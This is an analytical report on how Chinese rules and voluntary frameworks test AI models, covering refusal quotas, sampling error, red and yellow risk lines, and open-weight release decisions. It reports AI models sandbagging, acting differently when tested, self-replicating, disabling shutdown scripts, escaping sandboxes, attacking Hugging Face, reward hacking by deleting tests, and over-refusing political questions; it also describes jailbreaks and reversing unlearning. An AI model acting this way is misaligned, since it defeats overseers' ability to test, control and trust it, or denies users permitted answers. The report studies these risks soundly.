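To test refusals, the assessor draws at least 300 questions from each of the smaller banks. The model must refuse at least 285 of the 300 it should refuse and may refuse at most 15 of the 300 it should answer.

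The 95% refusal rate applies only to the sample from the must-refuse bank, which needs at least 500 questions. Some press accounts mix up the tests. 9to5Mac (2025), summarising a Wall Street Journal report, mentioned the rate alongside the 2,000 questions, which could leave readers thinking that a Chinese chatbot has to refuse nearly all of them.

The rest of the assessment covers the service around the model, and much of it is document review. The assessor looks for records of security audits and of searches for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. Users must be able to keep their input out of training. If they do this through a menu option, SAMR gives the example of a route that takes no more than four clicks. The assessor also interviews the manager responsible for intellectual property and the staff who monitor the service.

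### What sampling error does

A sample of 1,000 answers gives only an estimate of how a model behaves, so a model slightly below the pass mark can pass by luck. If a model's true qualified rate is 89%, on average 110 of its 1,000 answers will fail, with a standard deviation of about 10. The model passes if it has 100 failures or fewer, which happens about one time in six.

The standard reduces this chance by requiring 90% in both the human and the software check. If the two samples were independent, an 89% model would pass both about once in 35 attempts. If people and software judge the same 1,000 answers, the second check adds little protection against a lucky sample, and the chance stays near one in six. SAMR does not specify whether the samples must differ, and it does not limit how many times a provider can try. With a single sample per attempt, an 89% model has a better than even chance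 of passing at least once in four attempts.

The chance of a lucky pass in one sample also drops, to about one in eleven, if the 1,000 questions are drawn from a bank of only 2,000 and the model always gives the same answer to the same question. In that case, the sample estimates the model's performance on those 2,000 questions, which may be easier or harder than what users ask.

A model that meets the standard can also fail by chance. A model with a true rate of 91% fails a single sample about one time in eight, so a careful provider would aim for 92% or 93% before submitting a report. The refusal tests use smaller samples, so their results are less certain. A model that refuses 93% of the questions it should refuse, when the standard requires 95%, still passes about one time in ten.

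The test gives even weaker evidence about any single risk. If the bank holds only 20 questions about trade secrets, a sample of 1,000 will include about ten of them, too few to show whether the model protects trade secrets reliably.

### Why a model can fail by refusing too much

Under the standard, a model should refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to draw out illegal content, and answer all others. Without a limit on refusals, a provider could reach the 90% mark by training its model to refuse all sensitive questions, because a refusal contains no subversion, discrimination or defamation.

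The must-answer bank is designed to catch excessive refusals. It covers subjects that a nervous company would block first: China's political system, beliefs, national image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and heroic martyrs, as well as gender, age, occupation and health. Each of these 13 subjects needs at least 20 questions, 260 in all, and the provider chooses the other 240. SAMR gives no reason for the selection, but the state has its own interest in these answers, because a chatbot that refuses a pupil's question about the political system can't pass on the official account of it.

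The limit's effect in practice is doubtful. Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* tested nine Chinese and foreign models on 145 questions about Chinese politics, asking each question 100 times. When asked in Chinese, DeepSeek's model refused about 36% of the time and Baichuan's about 60%, while GPT-4o never refused. On 30 less sensitive topics, the Chinese models refused far less often.

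Pan and Xu took their questions from events censored on Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch reports and blocked Wikipedia pages. A sensible provider would not put many of these in its bank of questions the model must answer. A company can therefore keep refusals within the 5% limit on its own questions while its model refuses a third of Pan and Xu's. The models dated from 2023 and early 2025, before the national standard took effect, and the researchers caution that their comparison cannot prove that regulation caused the refusals.

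Some models gave a false answer instead of refusing. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses in Chinese were completely inaccurate, and one Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist. The standard calls for providers to improve accuracy but sets no pass mark for it. An invented biography counts against the qualified rate only if the provider's criteria class it as one of the 31 risks, such as harmful false information.

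Refusals can also come from filters separate from the model. In March 2025, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, sent 80 sensitive queries, each in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, to the chatbots of Baidu, DeepSeek, ByteDance, Moonshot and Alibaba. They found such filters blocking users' questions, the models' answers or web search results. Questions were blocked very consistently, and answers much less so. Sometimes a nearly complete answer reached the user's computer before the service withdrew it.

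The refusal test measures the model's own refusals, so it doesn't count harmless questions that an external filter blocks. A service can therefore reject more harmless questions than its score reflects.

### When an update calls for a new assessment

A provider must have a procedure for reassessing the model after "important" updates and upgrades, and the assessor checks that a record exists for each one. The provider does the reassessment itself, and the standard does not require it to send the results to the CAC or wait for approval.

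SAMR doesn't define "important". A new model with a different architecture would surely qualify. Further post-training is harder to classify, although it can change what a model refuses without changing its name or size. Under this wording, DeepSeek would decide whether its October update of V4.1-Flash needed a full assessment, a few hundred test questions or no testing. The standard also mentions retesting after any optimisation or update, but only as an example of how to improve a model's safety during training.

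Full retesting would not take long for a large developer. Software can judge 1,000 answers quickly, and people would review at least 1,000 answers for content and 600 for refusals. Retesting every public version would be reasonable, even at the pace of Chinese releases. Writing good questions and finding out why a model failed take longer, and this is the work a company under pressure can cut without leaving a gap in its records.

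### How much a pass is worth

The provider writes the questions, builds the classifiers and often runs the test itself, so it can make the test easy and still meet every minimum. Suppose the 870 questions it is free to choose are simple and its model handles all of them well. The model could then fail 200 of the 1,130 required questions, nearly 18%, and still have a qualified rate of 90% across all 2,000.

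The pass mark also combines all 31 risks in one number. A model could fail all 50 questions on terrorism and lose only 2.5 points. The must-refuse test might not catch it either. If the model answered all 20 terrorism questions in a bank of 500 and refused everything else, a sample of 300 would contain about 12 bad answers, within the limit of 15. This is an extreme case, and no company would want to launch such a model in China, but a separate minimum for each risk would rule it out.

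The provider can also train the model on the test questions. SAMR recommends building a bank of questions that provoke risky answers and using it to improve the model. The standard does not require a provider to exclude these questions from the bank used in the final assessment. Monthly updates help only if the new questions differ enough from the old ones. The result could also be misleading if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves better during the test.

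The CAC's own checks make up for some of this. NBC Chicago's *Socialist AI*, relaying a Financial Times report from July 2024, described local officials of the regulator asking models their own questions, many about politically sensitive topics and Xi Jinping. A Wall Street Journal article from the same month, quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*, reported that the regulator wanted companies to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions and another 5,000 to 10,000 that the model would refuse. These figures are at least ten times the standard's minimums, but they predate the final standard, and officials may have asked for less since.

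Companies find this official testing hard to predict. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* cites an employee of one AI company who told the Financial Times that the company had failed its first review for a reason that "wasn't very clear" and had to consult its peers. It passed the second time, after months. Agencies now coach companies for the tests much as tutors prepare students for exams, according to a Wall Street Journal article summarised by TelecomLive. The score alone can't show whether coaching has made a model safer on the listed risks or only taught the provider which answers the examiners like.

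A more serious limit is that the standard's list of risks has no separate category for severe ones, namely help with cyberattacks, help with biological or chemical weapons, and loss of human control over a model. A provider could include a question about nerve agents under terrorism or content prohibited by law, but it doesn't have to. In its 2024 document, TC260 at least told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for the use of AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. It gave no test for any of them, and SAMR left the passage out of the national standard. A developer that wants to know about these dangers must run other tests.

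The final standard contains much more detail than the May 2024 draft, including procedures for keeping personal information and copyrighted works out of training data unless the provider has permission. CSET's translators question whether the stricter parts can be enforced in an industry with such fierce competition and rapid releases. Under the personal information rule, for example, an assessor draws at least 4,000 items from all the training data, and if any of them contains personal information, the provider must show consent or another legal ground. For text gathered from the open web, that could mean tracing many strangers to get their consent.

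The police inspections support this doubt, since they found faults in how most of the companies handled training data. Enforcement seems firmer on politics and pornography. Pan and Xu cite the CAC's report on a campaign from April to July 2025, in which 360 and another company made their systems block such content more accurately. Baichuan also stopped using questionable data sources during the campaign, so the regulator does act on data in some cases.

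The best reply to these criticisms is that the standard sets a minimum for filing and that the industry helped to write it. The list of drafters names 41 organisations, including DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and MiniMax, as well as universities, CNCERT and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. ByteDance, Tencent and Moonshot are not on it. Companies that had to build these question banks could warn the committee about requirements that would not work. SAMR's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2024) described its aim as helping providers establish a "baseline", and the final introduction also refers to safety baselines.

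Companies helped draft the standard, which explains why the tests are workable but also gave them a say in how hard the tests would be. Between the draft and the final text, the committee tightened some requirements and loosened others. It moved the 90% pass mark from the appendix to the main text and extended the question banks to every language a service supports. It also replaced separate keyword and classifier checks, each on 1,000 questions, with a single software check, and dropped a requirement to assess the supply of chips and software. These changes look more like an effort to make the procedure usable than a victory for either side.

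Jia Kai, a governance scholar at Shanghai Jiao Tong University who is on the drafters' list, argued in a 2024 policy brief for Tsinghua University that regulators should treat the earlier technical document as a starting point for learning about AI risks, not as a rigid frame. He thought companies' own assessments were necessary because companies know their systems best, but warned that these assessments could achieve little without outside constraints. He also asked what regulators should do with the results. The final standard addresses this only in part, with rules for marking each item as compliant or non-compliant but none for how many failed items, or which ones, should stop a launch.

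## Assessing cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks

Several voluntary documents describe how developers can look for the severe risks that the national standard leaves out. Chinese developers have signed some of these documents and helped write others. The documents range from short promises to a detailed method with thresholds.

### The Seoul commitments and their Chinese counterpart

Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was the first Chinese developer to make an international promise of this kind. The British and South Korean governments launched the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Zhipu was the only Chinese developer of frontier models (the most advanced ones) among them. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that the organisers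 had approached other Chinese companies before the summit.

The signatories agreed to identify abilities that would make a model too dangerous and to plan what they would do if a model developed them. Each company sets its own thresholds, and the commitments include no penalty for a company that sets none.

In December 2024 the AI Industry Alliance published the AI Safety Commitments, a Chinese counterpart to the Seoul commitments. Seventeen companies signed, including DeepSeek. Singer counts sixteen of them as new to such promises, so Zhipu evidently signed both. The companies promised to carry out red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), to be open about what their models can and cannot do, to set up safety teams, and to take suitable precautions when releasing open-source models. They went further than the Seoul signatories on protecting data and infrastructure.

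They did not promise to set red lines. Singer suggests that thresholds could have looked too restrictive at a time when the government wanted to show companies that it would not overregulate AI.

CAICT and several partners, including Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Lab, issued an expanded version in July 2025, which IT之家 published in full. Signatories promise to name a person responsible for safety and to red-team each model before they release or update it. On paper this is stricter than the national standard, under which a provider reassesses a model only after "important" updates. The new version also includes a promise to study the misuse of AI in "frontier fields", but mentions neither cyberattacks nor weapons. Testing of large models is to focus on general reasoning and on uses such as medicine, finance and law, so a company could complete the promised testing without asking a model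 about pathogens.

The text sets no penalty either. CAICT said it would promote the commitments through disclosure, testing and verification. According to AI Safety in China, in February 2026 it extended its AI Safety Benchmark, a set of tests launched in 2024, to cover deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. CAICT works under the industry ministry, so a Chinese company has more reason to keep a promise to CAICT than one made in Seoul. The alliance's recommendations have also shaped later law. Singer traces the rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes to work its members did in 2019 and 2020.

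### Red lines and yellow lines

Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI wrote a much more specific document, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. They published the first version in 2025 and the second in July 2026. The framework is voluntary and open to any developer.

The framework has two kinds of threshold. A red line marks an outcome that nobody should accept. A yellow line is an early warning that a model's abilities could contribute to that outcome through a plausible chain of events. The idea appeared in *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), named after a graph on which safety and capability rise together along a 45-degree line. The paper proposes only basic testing for models below the yellow line and stronger evidence of safety for those above it.

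Assessors set a yellow line by considering three things together: the environment in which people use the model, the source of the threat, and the model ability that makes the harm possible. In an attack on a hospital's computers, the environment might include outdated hospital software and a model connected to hacking tools, and the source might be a criminal gang with no skilled programmers. The ability that matters most is the one the gang lacks, perhaps turning a known software flaw into a working attack. A model that does this well but writes clumsy phishing emails is more dangerous to the hospital than one with the opposite strengths.

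The thresholds divide models into three zones. Developers can put a green-zone model into routine use with continued monitoring. They need to strengthen a yellow-zone model's protections and control its deployment. If a model reaches the red zone, they should suspend development, deployment or both until they have reduced the risk.

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applied this method to 18 models from China, the United States and France, including DeepSeek's R1 and several of Alibaba's Qwen models:

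| Risk area | What the researchers looked for | Result, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Breaking into practice servers; turning a vulnerability into a working attack | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Biological and chemical | Finding errors in laboratory procedures; hazardous knowledge and willingness to share it | The lab could not rule out yellow for most models |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Shifting the opinions of people or other models in conversation | Most models in yellow |
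| Deception and scheming | Lying under pressure; underperforming on purpose in tests | Most in green, some reasoning models in yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Appearing to pursue the assigned goal while pursuing another | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Copying itself to other machines without supervision | Most in green, some reasoning models in yellow |
| Collusion | Several agents cooperating in fraud | Not rated |

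No model reached a red line, but newer models tended to have worse safety scores than older ones for cyber offence, persuasion and collusion. These results are out of date. AI Safety in China reported that, by August 2026, Concordia AI's separate monitoring platform showed several models past a key threshold.

The inconclusive biological result shows how hard this risk is to judge. A model may know a lot about viruses and still be of little use to somebody who can't run a laboratory, so the researchers also tested whether models could find the mistake in a failed procedure, the sort of help a novice would need. They concluded that they needed more detailed threat modelling before they could say more. Shanghai AI Lab's next update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), used harder cyberattack scenarios, studied agents that develop bad habits as they add to their own memory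 and tools, and tested countermeasures. But it covered only five areas, which did not include biological or chemical risks.

The scenario a tester chooses can also change the result. In another 2025 study, which AI Safety in China summarises, researchers at the same lab put 21 models into two situations where copying themselves would be a convenient solution, one where the service was overloaded and one where the model was losing computing resources. They recorded whether each model noticed the problem, formed an intention to copy itself, succeeded, and checked that the copy worked. More than half showed a tendency towards uncontrolled self-replication, although the lab had rated most models green for this risk. The two studies did not use the same set of models, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but a developer can rely on a green rating only for situations like the ones tested.

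### Lower thresholds for downloadable models

Yellow-zone protections mostly depend on controls that a developer gives up when it publishes weights.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to open-weight releases. Concordia AI and Z.ai wrote it together in November 2026, making Z.ai one of the few Chinese developers to have helped write rules for the kind of model it releases. The framework keeps the existing red and yellow lines but treats an open-weight model as having crossed them at a lower level of ability.

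They reason that anyone can run a downloaded model anywhere, so no provider can stop a misuse in progress. They conclude that the developer has to judge the model by what a capable attacker could make of it through further training. Only a well-funded group could retrain the largest models, but a group that removes a model's refusals can post the altered version online, where people with no technical skill can download it.

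The developer should therefore attack its own model before release by training it on harmful examples and editing its weights, then measure how much dangerous help the altered version gives. It should also let outside auditors examine the weights. These steps go beyond testing with a service's filters switched off, as DeepSeek plans to do for models it might publish, because switching off the filters leaves the model's trained refusals in place.

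Tse and colleagues review evidence that trained-in protections are weak. One such protection is "unlearning", in which developers try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model after training. Researchers have recovered such knowledge by training a model on as few as ten unrelated examples. Leaving dangerous material out of the original training data works better, because the weights then contain nothing to recover. Studies have found that this does not reduce performance on unrelated tasks. But filtering the data this way does not help when a user supplies the missing information, for example by giving the model access to scientific papers.

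They also suggest repeating the tests after any material change to training data, post-training methods, architecture, the tools a model can use or the way the developer releases it. This is much clearer than the national standard's term, an "important" update, and would probably cover most of the frequent updates that Chinese developers issue.

The method still leaves a lot to judgment. Tse and colleagues add a fourth factor, society's ability to withstand harm, for example through good cyber defences and checks on synthetic DNA orders. They recommend weighing all four factors together but give no formula, so two careful reviewers could put the same model in different zones.

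Their advice to compare each model with what is already available creates a different problem. They reason that a model well behind the best closed models adds little risk and needs only simple evaluation. If the usual estimate of a six-month lag counts as "well behind", developers could give even China's strongest releases the lightest checks. Tse and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem, warning that small increases in risk can add up over a series of releases that each look acceptable.

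They also leave loss of control out of their list of risks that open release makes worse, because they see no substantial evidence that it does. That may be right about how a model behaves. But if a model evades human control, its developer can correct a hosted version and cannot recall downloaded copies. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Moonshot's open model Kimi K3 got around the sandbox, an isolated test environment, that the British AI Security Institute was using to test it.

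### TC260's framework, from version 2.0 to 3.0

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework has more official weight than either the industry promises or the Shanghai method. The committee prepares it under the CAC's guidance and has published a new version every September since 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares the first version to a declaration and version 2.0, from 2025, to an instruction manual. Version 2.0 contained more than 30 measures for different stages of a system's life. One is that developers should be able to return to an earlier version of a model if a new one goes wrong. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, interpret that year's standards work as a sign of growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and about loss of control.

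CNCERT organised the drafting of version 2.0. For version 3.0, released on 14 September 2026, TC260 brought in the CAC's data and technology centre and the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, along with companies and research institutes, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes loss of control much more concretely than the committee's 2024 document for generative AI services. It cites industry reports of models that changed or disabled a shutdown script to continue a task, or recognised a test and deliberately did worse. In other cases, models broke out of an isolated environment into real outside systems to improve their test scores. The last description fits the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026.

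The section on cyberattacks covers two dangers. One is that AI lets unskilled people carry out complex attacks by giving instructions in plain language. The other is that an agent with a legitimate task may launch an attack unprompted because that is the easiest way to finish. A question bank of malicious requests will not reveal the second danger, since the user never asks for anything harmful. To test for it, the developer has to give the agent a realistic task, tools and an opportunity to break the rules, then watch what it does.

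TC260 finds fault with both closed and open release. Companies with closed models design the safety measures on their own, and outsiders have trouble checking them. With open models, other people can remove the safety measures.

TC260's framework gives more specific advice on agents than on weapons. According to OhmyNews, an appendix says that each agent should have its own identity and only the permissions it needs, that a person should approve high-risk actions, and that the operator should cancel an agent's credentials when retiring it. The framework also has five risk levels, based on how intelligent a system is and where and how widely people use it. On catastrophic risks, its opening principles call only for study of criteria that people could agree on.

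The list of *anquan* risks also includes foreign export controls that cut off supplies of chips and software.

A company that disregards the framework faces no penalty under it. But in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, called version 3.0 a benchmark that regulators may follow when supervising AI products. Agents are already subject to firmer official instructions. In May 2026 the CAC, the planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a risk. The Standard reports that the policy requires developers to improve their ability to detect, interrupt and recover from improper behaviour by agents.

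### What companies publish about their own work

DeepSeek has published the clearest example of a safety evaluation tied to a particular model. Its peer-reviewed paper on R1, published in *Nature* in September 2025, includes safety tests in the supplementary material. DeepSeek rated R1's built-in safety as moderate, about equal to that of a 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. It gave a higher rating to R1 combined with the risk-control system used in DeepSeek's own service. This system checks the user's message against a list of keywords, then has another DeepSeek model review flagged conversations, and withdraws any answer that model classifies as unsafe.

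The lower rating matters more for anyone who downloads R1, because the risk-control system does not come with the weights. DeepSeek published the weights in January 2025, eight months before the paper appeared, so early users chose the model without that information. Tse and colleagues also conclude from R1 that if somebody jailbreaks a reasoning model (gets round its refusals), its better reasoning makes the harmful answer more practical, and that further training can weaken its protections again.

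DeepSeek has since worked on reward hacking, in which a model raises its training score without doing the task properly. Suppose a developer rewards an agent for making a faulty program pass its tests. The agent can repair the program or delete the tests, and if training rewards both, it may learn to delete the tests. This matters for loss of control because some of the behaviour that worries TC260 began with a model trying to improve a score. In October 2026 AI Safety in China covered DeepSeek's methods for reducing reward hacking in agents. Such research can make a model safer, but a developer would also need to measure how often reward hacking still occurs in a released model.

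Alibaba described its whole process in April 2025, in a chapter of a joint report with the China Electronics Standardization Institute. According to AI Safety in China, Alibaba trains its models on safety examples suited to Chinese regulation and built two tools for red teaming. Moyu simulates attacks on a model in realistic use, and RedChain automatically generates multi-turn attacks in several languages. When the service receives a common sensitive question, it can use an approved answer from a library. Otherwise, software screens both the question and the model's reply.

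This useful description of methods shows that Alibaba uses many of the same techniques as Western developers. But the work mostly serves compliance with Chinese content rules, and Alibaba did not discuss catastrophic risks. Developers can use a red-teaming tool to test for advice on nerve agents as easily as for political insults, so the gap comes from what Alibaba chose to test for.

The technology news site TechNode reported that in 2026 ByteDance created a department for AI data and safety at the same level as Seed and Douyin, led by Wang Yinglei, a former TikTok executive. The department grew out of a data team that ByteDance set up in 2023, and its known work is mostly finding, generating, cleaning and checking training data. That work can improve safety, particularly if the team removes dangerous material before training, but the department's name is not evidence that it tests for severe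 risks.

Other statements are even more general. DeepSeek says it red-teams models throughout development, and advises users of its agents to restrict the agents' permissions and approve important actions themselves. Alibaba lists reliability, privacy and human oversight among its principles, and Tencent has a safety framework for data, algorithms and operations. Mint collected these statements, and none includes results that could show whether the measures work.

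### Whether voluntary commitments are enough

One argument for keeping these measures voluntary is that nobody yet knows which tests to require. Shanghai AI Lab's two studies of self-replication gave very different impressions within a year, and TC260 has revised its list of risks twice in two years. A law based on the tests of 2025 might have obliged companies to keep using them after agents had changed the problem. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that acting early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave people exposed. They count 12 companies worldwide that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025. Only a few jurisdictions had begun to make such practices law, so China is not unusual in relying on voluntary commitments.

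Voluntary documents can also influence companies more in China than elsewhere, because companies know that a ministry or the CAC backs the documents and may later make them binding. TC260's 2024 document on generative AI became the basis of the national standard within about a year.

However, that same case offers little reassurance about severe risks, because SAMR dropped the 2024 document's warning about them. Singer's examples of pledges that became law concern recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, where the state already had a strong interest in controlling information. They do not show that officials will do the same for biological risks.

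Competition is the other main objection. Testing a model properly by attacking it takes specialists, computing power and time, and a company that finds a problem may have to delay its launch. A rival that skipped this testing can launch on schedule and take that company's customers. In a market where one DeepSeek price cut can make competitors' shares fall sharply, a voluntary system puts the most careful developer at the greatest disadvantage.

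Outsiders also cannot easily find out which developers have been careful. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, explains in The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* that version 3.0 calls for developers to validate safety during training but gives independent evaluators no enforceable right to follow the training. Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed placing evaluators inside AI companies with continuing access, but American law does not require this either.

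Zhou Hui and Zhang Linghan, who led the two earlier expert drafts of an AI law, wrote an article in *Science* in 2025 with other legal scholars and industry figures, including Fu Hongyu of Alibaba and Wu Shaoqing of DeepSeek. According to AI Safety in China's summary, they defended the decision to regulate service providers and exempt research and open-source releases, and thought it had helped innovation. They also wanted simpler rules, perhaps in a single law.

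For frontier models, though, they recommended "a more cautious approach", because the misuse of open models could bring "extreme risks". They urged developers to be "more transparent and evidence-based" about their safety measures. Such evidence would be a test result for a named model, available when people decide whether to use the model. Neither Alibaba's description of its methods nor DeepSeek's late evaluation of R1 fully meets that standard.

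The proposal does not settle whether transparency should be compulsory. Under a voluntary system, a company could publish only its favourable results, but a legal duty to publish everything could discourage it from looking for problems or give attackers useful information. One compromise would be to require the tests and a public summary, and to send dangerous details only to a regulator.

China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard on the safety of AI agents, which Brian Tse, chief executive of Concordia AI, told Reuters would be the first of its kind in the world. The standard could require developers to test whether agents escape their limits or carry out attacks on their own. A test of whether a chatbot will help somebody grow a pathogen fits less naturally in a standard for agents, so testing for biological risks may remain voluntary for longer.

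## Choosing between open weights, paid access and delay

Once a developer has tested a model, it must decide who may use it and whether anyone may keep a copy. This decision determines what the developer can still do if the tests missed something. A company can publish the weights on launch day, publish them later, sell access through an app or API without releasing the weights, or restrict the most sensitive functions to verified users, an approach called trusted access.

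### What each option leaves in the developer's hands

| Option | What the developer can monitor | What it can revoke | What it can repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights on launch day | Use of its own service only | Access to its own service, but no downloaded copy | Its own service; owners of copies may ignore a corrected version |
| Weights after a delay | All use until publication, then its own service only | Everything until publication | Everything until publication |
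| Interface only | Requests and answers on its own servers | Single accounts or the whole model | The model and its filters, for all users at once |
| Trusted access | The same, plus who the users are and what they say they need | A customer's access to the sensitive functions | The same as with interface only |

Suppose somebody finds a jailbreak a month after launch that makes a model write working ransomware. A company that kept the weights private can block such requests the same day and search its records for other people who used the jailbreak. A company that published the weights can do the same on its own service, but criminals can keep using their copies. Kendra Schaefer, head of technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium, made the same comparison on the Trivium China Podcast in July 2026.

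Delaying the release of weights gives the developer the advantages of a closed model for a while. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to users on 16 July 2026 and uploaded the weights on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule. Eleven days of public use can reveal jailbreaks and faults that testers missed, but not what the model will do after somebody retrains it to remove its refusals, so the developer has to test that itself. A delay protects people only if some finding would make the company postpone the weights. Moonshot had set its date in advance, which looks more like a launch plan than a trial period.

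The best-known example of trusted access comes from the American company Anthropic, which gave its Mythos model only to organisations it trusted, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. It then made a version with reduced abilities for the public. This approach can shut out people with good reasons to use a model. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, it first tried commercial American models, but their safeguards could not distinguish attackers from companies defending themselves. It turned to Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2 instead. Verifying Hugging Face in advance might have prevented this problem, but few organisations know beforehand that they will need to be verified.

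### Why developers release quickly and openly

Chinese developers are short of computing power. According to Cheung and Wang, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% as much as the United States, which put it two years behind. America's four largest technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI in 2025, while their Chinese rivals together spent under $40 billion. Chinese chips fill only part of the gap, since Liang estimates that it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia.

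A chip that is answering users' questions can't train the next model. If a company publishes its weights, other people run the model on their own hardware, and the company gains users without paying to serve them. Chinese chipmakers can also adapt their products to the model directly.

The United States worsened the chip shortage in November 2026. Chinese companies had been renting advanced chips in data centres outside China, which American export controls did not prevent. Under a rule in force since 19 November, a supplier may need an American licence to send such chips to a foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. Data centres that already do so have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, according to AnJie Broad's *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026). A developer that can't rent enough chips abroad has one more reason to let foreign companies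 host its models for their own customers.

The chip shortage also makes safety testing harder, because tests need chips too. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of that year's World AI Conference in Shanghai, heard several people argue that American restrictions lead labs to cut corners on testing. Companies that want the restrictions lifted have an interest in saying so, but they are right that the shortage makes testing harder.

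Graylin and colleagues report that chatbots and other text services earn little in China, although customers there do pay for video generation. Developers therefore depend on foreign customers for growth, and a rising share of their revenue comes from abroad, though Graylin and colleagues give no figures for that share. In 2025 people downloaded Chinese open models more often than American ones for the first time, and developers have made more than 100,000 variants of Qwen on Hugging Face, according to Cheung and Wang.

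Developers earn nothing directly from downloads of open weights, but the downloads can lead to paid business. Li Zixuan, who works on product strategy at Z.ai, described this in an interview that Cheung and Wang quote. Z.ai's flagship was a closed model in 2024, and the success of DeepSeek's R1 persuaded the company's managers that open weights could make it famous and later bring in business through its API. Li added that American customers wouldn't accept a Chinese company's API. Customers who distrust the company can run an open model without sending the company any data, and some who like the model may pay for it later.

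Fame also attracts investors and staff. Webster thinks other startups learned this from the attention DeepSeek received. DeepSeek raised about 150 billion yuan in 2026, yet Graylin and colleagues say it has no conventional business model. In their view, its valuation rests on its reputation as a national champion and on the expectation that the state, which now owns part of it, will support it. DeepSeek would risk that reputation by closing its models.

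Developers considering a delay also have to account for how quickly rivals release models. More than 100 models were on show at the Shanghai conference in 2025, and far fewer a year later, as weaker developers dropped out. DeepSeek's five releases between late April and mid-October came about six weeks apart on average. A rival that held a model back for three months of extra testing would probably have to compete with a new DeepSeek model released during that time.

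### What holds developers back

Open weights suit a company with a large cloud business less well, because anyone with enough hardware can download the model and sell access to it in competition with the developer. Alibaba has the servers to run its models for many customers, and it hopes to sell those customers other cloud services. ByteDance, which also has a cloud arm, keeps its Doubao models closed. A company can recover some of the lost income through the licence. Webster notes that Alibaba followed Moonshot in seeking a share of the revenue from outside companies that host its models.

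Misuse has become harder to dismiss. In October 2026 researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries, according to Bloomberg's Ding and Anderson. Ding and Anderson do not specify whether the hackers ran downloaded copies or used DeepSeek's own service, where the company could have cut them off. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said the following month that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological abilities, would become strong enough to do harm. Some developers now reduce a model's hacking ability before publishing it, as Tencent did with Hy4 and Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

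An engineer at Z.ai was more relaxed, telling Cheung and Wang that few people have enough computing power to run the largest models on a scale that could threaten China, and that the United States, which does, already has stronger models. This argument is reasonable for hostile states but weaker for criminals, who may need only a few rented servers to attack a hospital. It also covers only the threat to China.

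A developer's decision can also affect its reputation abroad and that of other Chinese companies. Developers publish weights partly to win foreign trust, and a single bad incident could lose that trust for all of them. Webster compares the likely reaction to a cyber disaster caused by a Chinese model with the recriminations against China over Covid. Foreign customers might then avoid every Chinese model, as some American politicians already want them to. Cheung and Wang report that by July 2026 the debate in Washington had moved towards banning open models by country of origin.

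### Alibaba's changes of course

Alibaba changed its policy on publishing the weights of its best models several times in 2026. In January it had published most of the Qwen family but was selling Qwen 3 Max only through its API. Chinese media reported that the technical team wanted to publish the weights in full, while managers cared more about API revenue. This disagreement may have contributed to the departure of Zhou Jingren, then chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud, according to Cheung and Wang. Alibaba then withheld the weights of the strongest Qwen 3.6 model, returned to open weights with Qwen 3.8, and withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max in November.

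Alibaba's moves from closed release in the spring to open weights in the summer and back to closed release in the autumn don't show that it became less careful about safety and then more careful again. Webster thinks the company most likely closed Qwen 3.6 for business reasons, and heads of Chinese labs told Graylin and colleagues much the same about Alibaba's closed models in general. The order of events supports this explanation. If Alibaba had withheld Qwen 3.6 because it was dangerous, it would have needed a reason, such as better safeguards, to publish the newer flagship Qwen 3.8 soon afterwards. The change that came with Qwen 3.8 was a request for a share of hosts' revenue, which reduced the cost of publishing the weights.

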